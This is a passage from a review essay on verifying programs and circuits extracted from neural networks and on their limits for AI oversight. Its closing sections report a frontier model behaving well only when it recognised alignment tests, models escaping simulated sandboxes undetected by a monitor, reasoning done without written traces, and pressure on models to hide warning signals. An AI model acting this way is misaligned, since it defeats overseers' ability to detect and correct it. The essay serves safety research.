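The list is short enough that running the circuit on every prompt would settle equivalence. Somani agrees, but replies that verification also provides prompts that prove each edge necessary, exact checks of invariance, robustness radii, explicit counterexamples and a traceable path from the model's weights to exact arithmetic. Some of these benefits are small. Edge necessity and invariance also involve only the listed prompts, so enumeration could check them too. Edge necessity is also almost automatic in a chain, because cutting any link stops information about the opening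 mark from reaching the output. The circuit then gives the same answer to every prompt and is wrong on half of them, which accounts for the 640.

Enumeration alone can't prove robustness, but robustness follows directly from the margins and the formula above. The result covers changes to the last residual vector, after the circuit has run, not changes to the prompt. Because the proof uses exact arithmetic, it has no rounding errors, but the running model can still have them.

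The backup route is a bigger problem for using the circuit as an explanation. The three edges are enough to produce the right answers, but the full model seldom needs the program head. It does need other parts of the circuit, since removing the whole circuit selected by pruning left only 710 of the 1,280 answers correct. Editing the program to change how the model closes quotations might therefore leave some of the old behaviour in place. Somani replies that redundancy in the original model is different from a bypass created by training, and that researchers can tell them apart by freezing the weights. This test doesn't explain what the backup route does, but it is probably the most useful idea in the paper, because it applies whenever researchers install a readable component and want to know whether training has made the model bypass it.

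Somani suggests that the method could work on ordinary models with softmax, since the solver never has to encode the frozen parts, but has not tested this. The bracket task also remains unverified at GPT-2 scale.

### Proving that a circuit matches its model

Hadad and colleagues use a verifier to choose the circuit. They join a copy of the circuit to the full network so that both receive the same input, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance of each other for every small change to an image. They drop each component that the verifier proves unnecessary, as in the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations.

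They compared this with the usual approach of testing each deletion on sampled inputs. The table gives the average number of components per circuit and the share of circuits found by sampling that stayed close to the network throughout the region. All the circuits found with the verifier stayed close throughout the region.

| Images | Size with sampling | Size with verifier | Sampled circuits that held up | Time with verifier |
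|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second, so the guarantee takes much longer to compute, but it requires only a few extra components. Hadad and colleagues can also rule out the kind of redundancy in the example with two copies of $x_1$. They prove that, under certain conditions, one pass leaves a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The main condition is that the verifier checks every value the deleted components could take, not just zero. All their networks classify images, and the guarantees cover only small regions around particular images.

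### Guarantees for unmodified language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it. They calculated bounds on a head's attention over all small changes to the token embeddings, without using a solver. Earlier researchers had identified heads 0.1 and 0.10 as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues proved that head 0.10 always kept the same main target when embeddings changed by up to 0.0005. They could prove this for head 0.1 on only one sentence.

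The guarantee applies to changes too small to replace a single word. By the paper's estimate, even a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Beyond the first layer, the published results are weaker than proofs because they also rely on error estimates from samples, multiplied by a safety factor. A stable target shows only where a head attends, so it doesn't establish what the circuit computes.

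Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examine surrogates that researchers already use to interpret language models, including sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using a long list of features. For each layer, they take the internal vectors produced by rewordings of a sentence and bound the largest difference between surrogate and model anywhere in the region these vectors span. In GPT-2, the difference was substantial and grew in later layers. Training an autoencoder using the verifier's bounds cut the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to the model, whose next-token prediction changed for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

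A different guarantee addresses the problem that circuits can depend on the examples used to find them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeat an existing search on many random subsets of the examples. They keep a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If each example is left out with probability $p$, the decision to keep it would survive any

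$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples, with high statistical confidence. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, $r$ is 5. On GPT-2, this gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges at the same or better accuracy. The guarantee concerns which components the search selects, so a circuit can be stable without matching the model on new inputs.

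### Proofs that are shorter than enumeration

A solver can also prove properties of a program. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) translates programs in C-RASP, the counting-based dialect of RASP, into a language that already has fast SMT-based checkers. This could help check properties of an extracted program, but someone would still have to show that the program matches the transformer.

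Compact proofs connect the explanation and the network more directly and offer an answer to the objection about enumeration. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) studies small one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Running such a model on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make it possible to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. For example, if a neuron behaves identically on a group of inputs according to the explanation, the proof needs to check only one of them. If the explanation leaves out something important, the proof has to use a worst-case bound for the missing part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

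*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this method to compare two explanations of networks that had learned operations from abstract algebra. For one network, a proof based on the better explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while a proof based on the other guaranteed only 0%. Both proofs covered the same network, so the difference measures how much each explanation captures. By this standard, we can learn little about the quality of the GPT-2-sized model's program from its 66-second proof, because the proof still checks all 1,280 prompts one at a time.

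Compact proofs are also hard to scale. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors compound through the calculation and weaken the bound, even in a one-layer model without MLP layers. People have also written these proofs by hand, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes this as the main bottleneck for larger models.

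## When is an extracted program a faithful explanation?

Researchers call an extracted program faithful for several different reasons, and a program can be faithful in one sense but not in another. There are four separate demands:

1. The program agrees with the network on a sample of inputs.
2. It agrees with the network on every input in the domain.
3. It still agrees when a researcher changes its intermediate values and the matching parts of the network.
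4. A person can understand it well enough to use it.

A program can meet any of the first three and fail the next.

### Fitting the sample

Perfect agreement on a sample is easy to achieve. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, point out that for any classifier and any dataset, some decision tree matches the classifier on every item. The tree can keep splitting, overfitting if necessary, until each leaf contains only one class.

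In one example from Amgoud and colleagues, a classifier takes two bits and outputs 1 when they differ. The sample contains only (0,0), where the output is 0, and (0,1), where it is 1. A tree that outputs the second bit matches the sample but is wrong on both other inputs, (1,0) and (1,1). They acknowledge that the choice of tree is essentially arbitrary outside the sample.

Reasons drawn from a sample can also contradict one another. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals, "gives milk" is enough to classify the antelope as a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to classify the crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but one that did would be classified as both a mammal and a bird. Amgoud and colleagues can avoid such conflicts by keeping only reasons compatible with all the others. The antelope's reason then lists 14 of the 16 features, which they consider too long to be very informative.

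### Finding rare disagreements

Testing on fresh inputs will expose a tree that has merely memorised its sample, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. If a program and a network differ on one input in a million, the chance that 100,000 random tests reveal it is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If an extracted program disagrees with the network on one input in a million, it would take about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. If people used the network ten million times a day on similar inputs, the program's output would differ from the network's about ten times a day.

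A directed search can do much better than random sampling if it can detect partial progress. Suppose a network behaves differently only when its input contains a particular six-digit code. A random code has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. If the network's score shifts slightly with each correct digit, a search can work out one digit at a time, which takes at most 54 changes. If the score stays the same until all six digits are correct, the search has nothing to guide it and needs about half a million tries on average.

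A solver can use the network's weights to check whether the extracted program ever disagrees with the network. Without access to the weights, the only way to rule out a disagreement is to try every input.

### Testing the steps as well as the output

The networks $M$ and $N$ from the first section both output 1 if and only if two integers differ by at least 2, so the same program is exactly equivalent to both. An interchange intervention can show which of them follows the program's steps. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but overwrites some units with the values they take on another input, called the source. This is activation patching, except that the researcher also makes the corresponding change to the program and compares the two outputs.

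The comparison requires an alignment $\Pi$, which matches each intermediate variable $V$ of the program to a set of units $\Pi(V)$. Write $P_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ for the program's output on base $b$ when $V$ has the value it takes on source $s$, and use the same notation for the network. In the simplest version, the program is a causal abstraction of the network if

$$P_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$$

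for every variable $V$ and all inputs $b$ and $s$ in the domain. When $b$ and $s$ are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, so a causal abstraction must also match the network on every ordinary input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, measure partial success by the share of interventions on which the outputs match, which they call interchange intervention accuracy.

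Suppose the program computes $p$, which is true when $a-b \geq 2$, and $q$, which is true when $b-a \geq 2$, and outputs "$p$ or $q$". We align $p$ with the first unit of each network and $q$ with the second. We then intervene on $p$ and the first unit, using $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,0)$ as the source.

| | First value, from the source | Second value, from the base | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
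| Program | $p$ is false | $q$ is false | 0 |
| $M$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $N$ | 1 | 1 | 1, because $1 + 1 > 1.5$ |

The 64 bases, 64 sources and two variables give 8,192 possible interventions. $M$ matches the program on all of them, while $N$ fails on 98, for an accuracy of 98.8%. A random sample of 50 interventions would miss all 98 failures about 55% of the time.

The test may seem too strict, because no pair of numbers sets both units of $N$ to 1. Geiger and colleagues point out that an intervention in their own example also creates a state that no input could produce. Their network computes "and" correctly on all four inputs but has an accuracy of only 81.25%. Such failures don't matter for predicting the network's outputs, but they do matter to someone who plans to edit one part of the network and expects the program to predict the result, because the edit may create such a state.

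The test is easier to pass when the program is less detailed. If the program's only intermediate variable is whether the numbers differ by at least 2, and that variable is aligned with both units together, then both $M$ and $N$ pass every test. Overwriting both units replaces the whole layer, which has the same effect as running the network on the source input, so we learn nothing new about the network's steps from the test.

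Replacing neurons' values with values from other inputs can also correct a misleading ablation result. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so although the answer depended on them, there was no sign that they stored anything about a particular capital.

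### The choice of alignment

A network can fail the test with one alignment and pass it with another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with another network that computes "and". Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both. Interventions on single units can give the wrong output, but every intervention gives the right output if the researcher first rotates the hidden vector back and intervenes along the new axes.

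Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find a rotation of a network's hidden activations that aligns them with a program's variables. In one test, the network received two pairs of items and decided whether the pairs either both matched or both didn't. The obvious program compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results. With the learned alignment, the network matched this program on 100% of interventions.

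Allowing more complicated alignments makes the test easier to pass, until passing it means nothing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if an alignment can use any reversible function of a layer's vector, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Ann thanked" with the name that appears only once. The untrained models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough alignment they matched an algorithm for it on 100% of interventions.

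Researchers usually avoid this problem by allowing only linear alignments, such as rotations. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear alignment could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in an alignment. They found that simpler alignments were enough as training progressed, which suggests that researchers should report an alignment's complexity along with its accuracy.

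### More than one explanation can pass

Several programs may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when two bits differ. Many formulas compute this function, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". The network was small enough for the researchers to list its possible circuits, and they found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed every interchange intervention, with 159 different alignments between them.

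The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network. It fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, so results from tiny networks with spare capacity may overstate the problem. But the problem doesn't seem to be limited to tiny networks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Yavuz found a similar ambiguity in three pretrained language models. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In 28 cases, changing all 12 neurons flipped the model's preferred answer. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it alone. The finding concerns components rather than programs, but it means that a statement such as "these neurons produce the answer" may be only one of several equally good explanations. A backup route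 around a circuit, like the one Somani found, creates the same problem.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the language of the explanation, because decision trees that are built differently can compute the same function, a problem that *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) addresses. One tree might test age first and another income, which could give readers different ideas about what matters most. Extraction also varies from run to run. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) repeatedly extracted trees from the same kind of model, a random forest that predicts diabetes. Even with 20,000 samples for each estimate, only 67% of corresponding nodes were identical in two typical trees. With an older method that generated fewer examples for the deeper nodes, 25% were identical.

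Even an exhaustive search rules out only the programs in its grammar, so finding no program doesn't show that none exists. Similarly, a failed intervention test rules out a program only under the alignment the researcher used.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but make identical predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. If they want to predict it, any exactly equivalent program will do, and they can choose the clearest one. For control, the program needs to pass tests of the particular changes they intend to make.

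### Comparing networks without choosing a program

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks have the same explanation without choosing a program to explain either one. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect how it does the task. They then check whether the first network's internal vectors are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the second network. They measure closeness by how well a linear formula can convert one set of vectors into the other. They then swap the two networks and repeat the comparison.

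The score, called congruity, is close to 1 if both networks use the same algorithm, because each result should then be about equally likely, and close to 0 if a network is nearly always closer to its own variant. In tests of the six programs for detecting rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 10, pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. The score can therefore detect partial similarities as well as exact matches.

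Sun and Toneva also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, another family of language models, on completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier researchers had found similar circuits within each family but different ones between them. The congruity scores fit this pattern, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. However, the method relied on the earlier circuit research to determine which components it could safely change, and two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

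Whether two networks have the same explanation also depends on how detailed the explanation is. An explanation that describes only inputs and outputs is the same for every network that computes the function, while one that includes every weight is different for networks whose weights differ even trivially. Sun and Toneva therefore define equivalence relative to a chosen level of detail.

### Can people use the program?

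An exact program can still be too long to understand, like the 2,145-line Transformer Program that lists symbols by frequency. Even a short program may be hard to use, so researchers need to test it on people.

Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two explanations of the diabetes model, a tree with 31 nodes and a shorter list of rules. The students answered five questions about each, such as whether it classified a certain group of patients as high risk. They did significantly better with the tree ($p = 0.02$). The largest reported gap was on a question about which parts of the explanation applied to certain patients, which 91% answered correctly for the tree and 65% for the rules. A second test, using explanations of a cart-pole controller, found no significant difference.

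These questions were about the explanation, not the model behind it, and neither model was a neural network. A person can reliably predict a model's output only if they read the explanation correctly and the explanation matches the model. Suppose someone applies a program correctly 91% of the time, and the program matches a network with two possible outputs on 90% of inputs. If the errors are independent, that person will predict the network's output correctly about 83% of the time.

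Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, tested prediction more directly. They recruited 231 people online and showed them videos of a simulated car on a motorway. Participants predicted the car's next actions in four situations, then repeated the task with an explanation of the car's policy. Each person received a decision tree, a description in ordinary text, a simplified text or a program of "if … else" statements.

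People answered more questions correctly with the tree than with either text, by an estimated margin of about 1.3 answers out of four over the simplified text and 1.1 over the ordinary one. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and those with little experience of computer science also made better predictions with it. One participant found the program "functionally useless" for the task. People's opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. This also limits what we can learn from the interpretability ratings that 19 practitioners gave Kohler and colleagues' Pong program. Tambwekar and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without an explanation, so they couldn't separate the benefit of the explanations from that of practice. Their tree was also the car's actual policy, so participants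 faced no extraction errors.

*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) describes a study that comes closer to testing extracted programs. People saw a robot's camera image and logic programs extracted from the responses of its neurons, then guessed how the robot would steer next. There were 62 questions for each of two kinds of network. People tended to be more accurate when they found the programs useful, but the researchers call the experiment "minimal" and want more rigorous studies. There is still little evidence that extracted programs help people predict what neural networks will do.

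## What could extracted programs do for oversight?

An overseer might be a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a government institute. An extracted program could help any of them find faults in a model, certify part of it, replace part of it with code, or check whether an old explanation still holds after retraining. Researchers have demonstrated some of these uses on small networks, but all the uses are still proposals for frontier models, the most capable ones.

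### Finding departures from the intended rule

An overseer who has a written version of the intended rule can compare it with the extracted program and run the network on inputs where the two differ. The program doesn't have to be very accurate, because the overseer can confirm each suspected fault on the network itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues found real mistakes using automata that described their networks poorly. The overseer doesn't need the weights, as long as they can query the network freely. But an inaccurate program can also hide faults, so a search that finds none is only weak evidence that the network has none.

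The main obstacle is that nobody has a formal specification of harm. A rule against misinformation is much harder to write down than a rule about closing brackets. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that even a genuine photograph can be misleading out of context, and that a chatbot's developers can't know where its answers will end up. Overseers can formalise narrower rules, such as that an agent never deletes files outside its own folder, but a counterexample search would then find only violations of those rules.

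### Certifying a component

Somani wants to prove claims about parts of a model on declared domains. One such claim might be that a circuit never activates a forbidden feature on any prompt in the domain. He compares this with a web browser, where engineers can prove that particular routines use memory safely, even though nobody can prove that the whole program will never crash.

The domain has to include the prompts that matter, which are hard to specify. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, while the proof for Somani's quote circuit covered 1,280 prompts. A template can define a much larger domain than a list, but an attacker can write a prompt that doesn't fit the template.

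The component also has to control the behaviour in question. The browser comparison is weaker here because programmers divide a browser into routines with defined interfaces, whereas every component of a transformer writes to the same residual stream. Even if one circuit provably never produces a harmful answer, another part of the model still might.

Another problem is that the solver needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have if the weights are closed. A developer could run the solver and publish the result, but outsiders would have to trust it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, suggest that secure hardware could check zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Applying such proofs to circuits in a secret model would be a large step beyond that.

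### Replacing a component with code

If a developer replaces a component of the model with the program that explains it, the overseer can read code that the model actually runs. Hayes and colleagues have done this with attention heads, as has Somani, though it made the models somewhat worse at predicting text. The replacement gives the overseer control only if the rest of the model depends on the code, and redundancy can prevent that, as it did in Somani's model.

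Redundancy matters less when the code is placed at the output, like the shields that override a controller's unsafe actions, because every action has to pass through the code. But a shield needs a formal definition of "unsafe", and although we have one for tasks like controlling a pendulum, we don't have one for most conversations.

### Rechecking an explanation after retraining

Developers update their models often, and an explanation of the old version may be wrong about the new one. If they kept the extracted program, they could run the checker again to compare it with the new version. Any counterexample would be an input on which the behaviour has changed, though a person would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement. Somani's checks took about a minute, so developers could repeat checks of that size after every training run.

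But a program can keep matching the outputs after the mechanism has changed. This could have happened with the copying network that switched methods while Huang and colleagues were training it. A developer who cares about the mechanism would also have to repeat the interventions, and perhaps search again for the components that match the program's variables. Somani avoided this by freezing every weight outside the program heads, but ordinary retraining can change all the weights.

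### How much understanding does oversight need?

Researchers disagree about whether exact explanations are worth pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They were disappointed by the field's progress, including their own. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of going away, and networks compensate for deleted components, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Modern models also use tools and reason at length, so the algorithm to be explained is much more complicated. The team now chooses measurable tasks on current models that stand in for future safety problems, and tries the simplest methods first.

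Anthropic's existing alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal vectors linked to this recognition. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared roughly 8% of the time. A program fitted to the model's answers on the original tests would have reproduced the good behaviour and so missed the problem.

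Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will keep working on future models. Gao compares less ambitious methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, whereas a proper debugger quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Researchers can also measure progress, for instance by replacing a model's activations with those an explanation predicts and seeing how much performance falls. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

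One reader of Gao's post objects that models absorb so much detail about the world that no person could hold a full explanation in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, someone would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. Another reader defends the goal of a full explanation, arguing that simpler methods are limited. If developers rely on a warning signal from inside the model, they create pressure for models to hide whatever triggers it. Someone who understands the cause of a problem could correct that cause directly and might be harder to mislead.

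*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, complains instead that interpretability methods have to compete with easier ones that never look inside the model, so the work that survives is whatever performs best, even if it adds no understanding. Nanda and colleagues answer a similar concern by pointing out that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

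Somani's position lies between these two. He accepts that a transformer probably won't reduce to a single program and that several explanations may be equally valid, but he wants each explanation to be exact within its stated limits. His aim, which he calls "debuggability", is for researchers to be able to find the mechanism behind a fault, change it predictably, and prove that the change does no damage elsewhere in the domain. In an 80,000 Hours interview on "the race to read AI minds", Nanda said he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. He said he prefers a portfolio of methods, including probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors.

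Somani expects formal search to expose any route around a mechanism. But in his experiment with a GPT-2-sized model, the four properties he checked all concern the circuit alone, so none could reveal the backup route in the full model. To rule out such routes, the solver's query would have to include the whole model, which was too large.

Recent work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives the ambitious side some support. Cammarata, in *Neurons Are Already Clean*, writes that a 2023 project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. In preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses examined had one main job and only 2–4% were not yet understood. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also find that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions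 can capture what they do. If this holds up, a synthesiser could use individual neurons as the variables in its programs, without first having to find meaningful directions. However, Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing when each neuron is active also does not explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

### Replacing the whole network with provable code

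Tegmark and Omohundro would go much further and replace the network. They argue that neural networks are powerful because of how they learn, not how they run. Gradient descent can improve weights a little at a time, whereas a search for the best program must choose among exponentially many candidates. Once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code should be able to run it just as efficiently.

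Under one proposal, an AI learns an algorithm and another AI extracts it as proof-carrying code, software with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Hardware would check the proof and would not run code without one. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. One proof checker that covers most of mathematics is only 300 lines of Python.

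Researchers have demonstrated the extraction step only on small tasks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls his example a toy. It appears to be the binary adder that Michaud and colleagues verified in Dafny. Because only the code would run, a proof about the code is enough for this plan, even if the code and the network sometimes disagree. But the code has to be good enough to replace the network.

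Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, predicts in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people will still have to manage the risks of the networks that remain. Tegmark and Omohundro want to translate language models into code because they consider the models too messy to verify easily, but the same messiness makes the translation difficult.

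They also argue that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people across most tasks. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a hostile AGI may find out how. But the theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof, so a system could be safe even if its proof is too long for anyone to find or check. A proof would also guarantee safety in the real world only if the axioms describe that world accurately.

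Dickson's main objection concerns that description. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that when a proof is based on a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

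The disagreement is sharpest over machines that synthesise DNA, which Tegmark and Omohundro think should not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating a human body, with its roughly 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A reader of Dickson's post counters that the proof could be narrower, showing, for example, that a machine can't make certain known pathogens. Engineers could specify that, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that the specification leaves out.

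Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also clarified that he focuses on protecting infrastructure from AI, for example by proving that software has no security holes. An untrusted AI could design such a system and supply the proof, and a trusted checker would verify the proof. This is more achievable than proving that an AI will behave well, and AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023. But this approach doesn't require anyone to explain the AI, so it gives little reason to extract programs from networks.

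### How overseers inspect frontier models now

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring arrangement, in which one AI model reviews another's actions and written reasoning and is meant to stop it before it causes harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

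These methods are getting less reliable. In AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), they found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

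AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so roughly 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

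Anthropic has changed its interpretability research in response to similar concerns. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how networks work. It now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that read a model's internal activations and investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

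One tool for oversight is the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. This version applies one linear map at each layer, so it takes little compute to run, but a person or another model has to interpret the list of words it produces.

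Monitors, probes, steering and lenses all work without producing a program or a proof. There seems to be no published case of a laboratory or public institute using a synthesised or solver-checked explanation to inspect a frontier model. AISI's escape tests, however, involve a rule that is comparatively easy to formalise, because engineers can specify which files and network connections a sandbox allows. The easiest property to prove is that the sandbox enforces this rule whatever the model inside it does.
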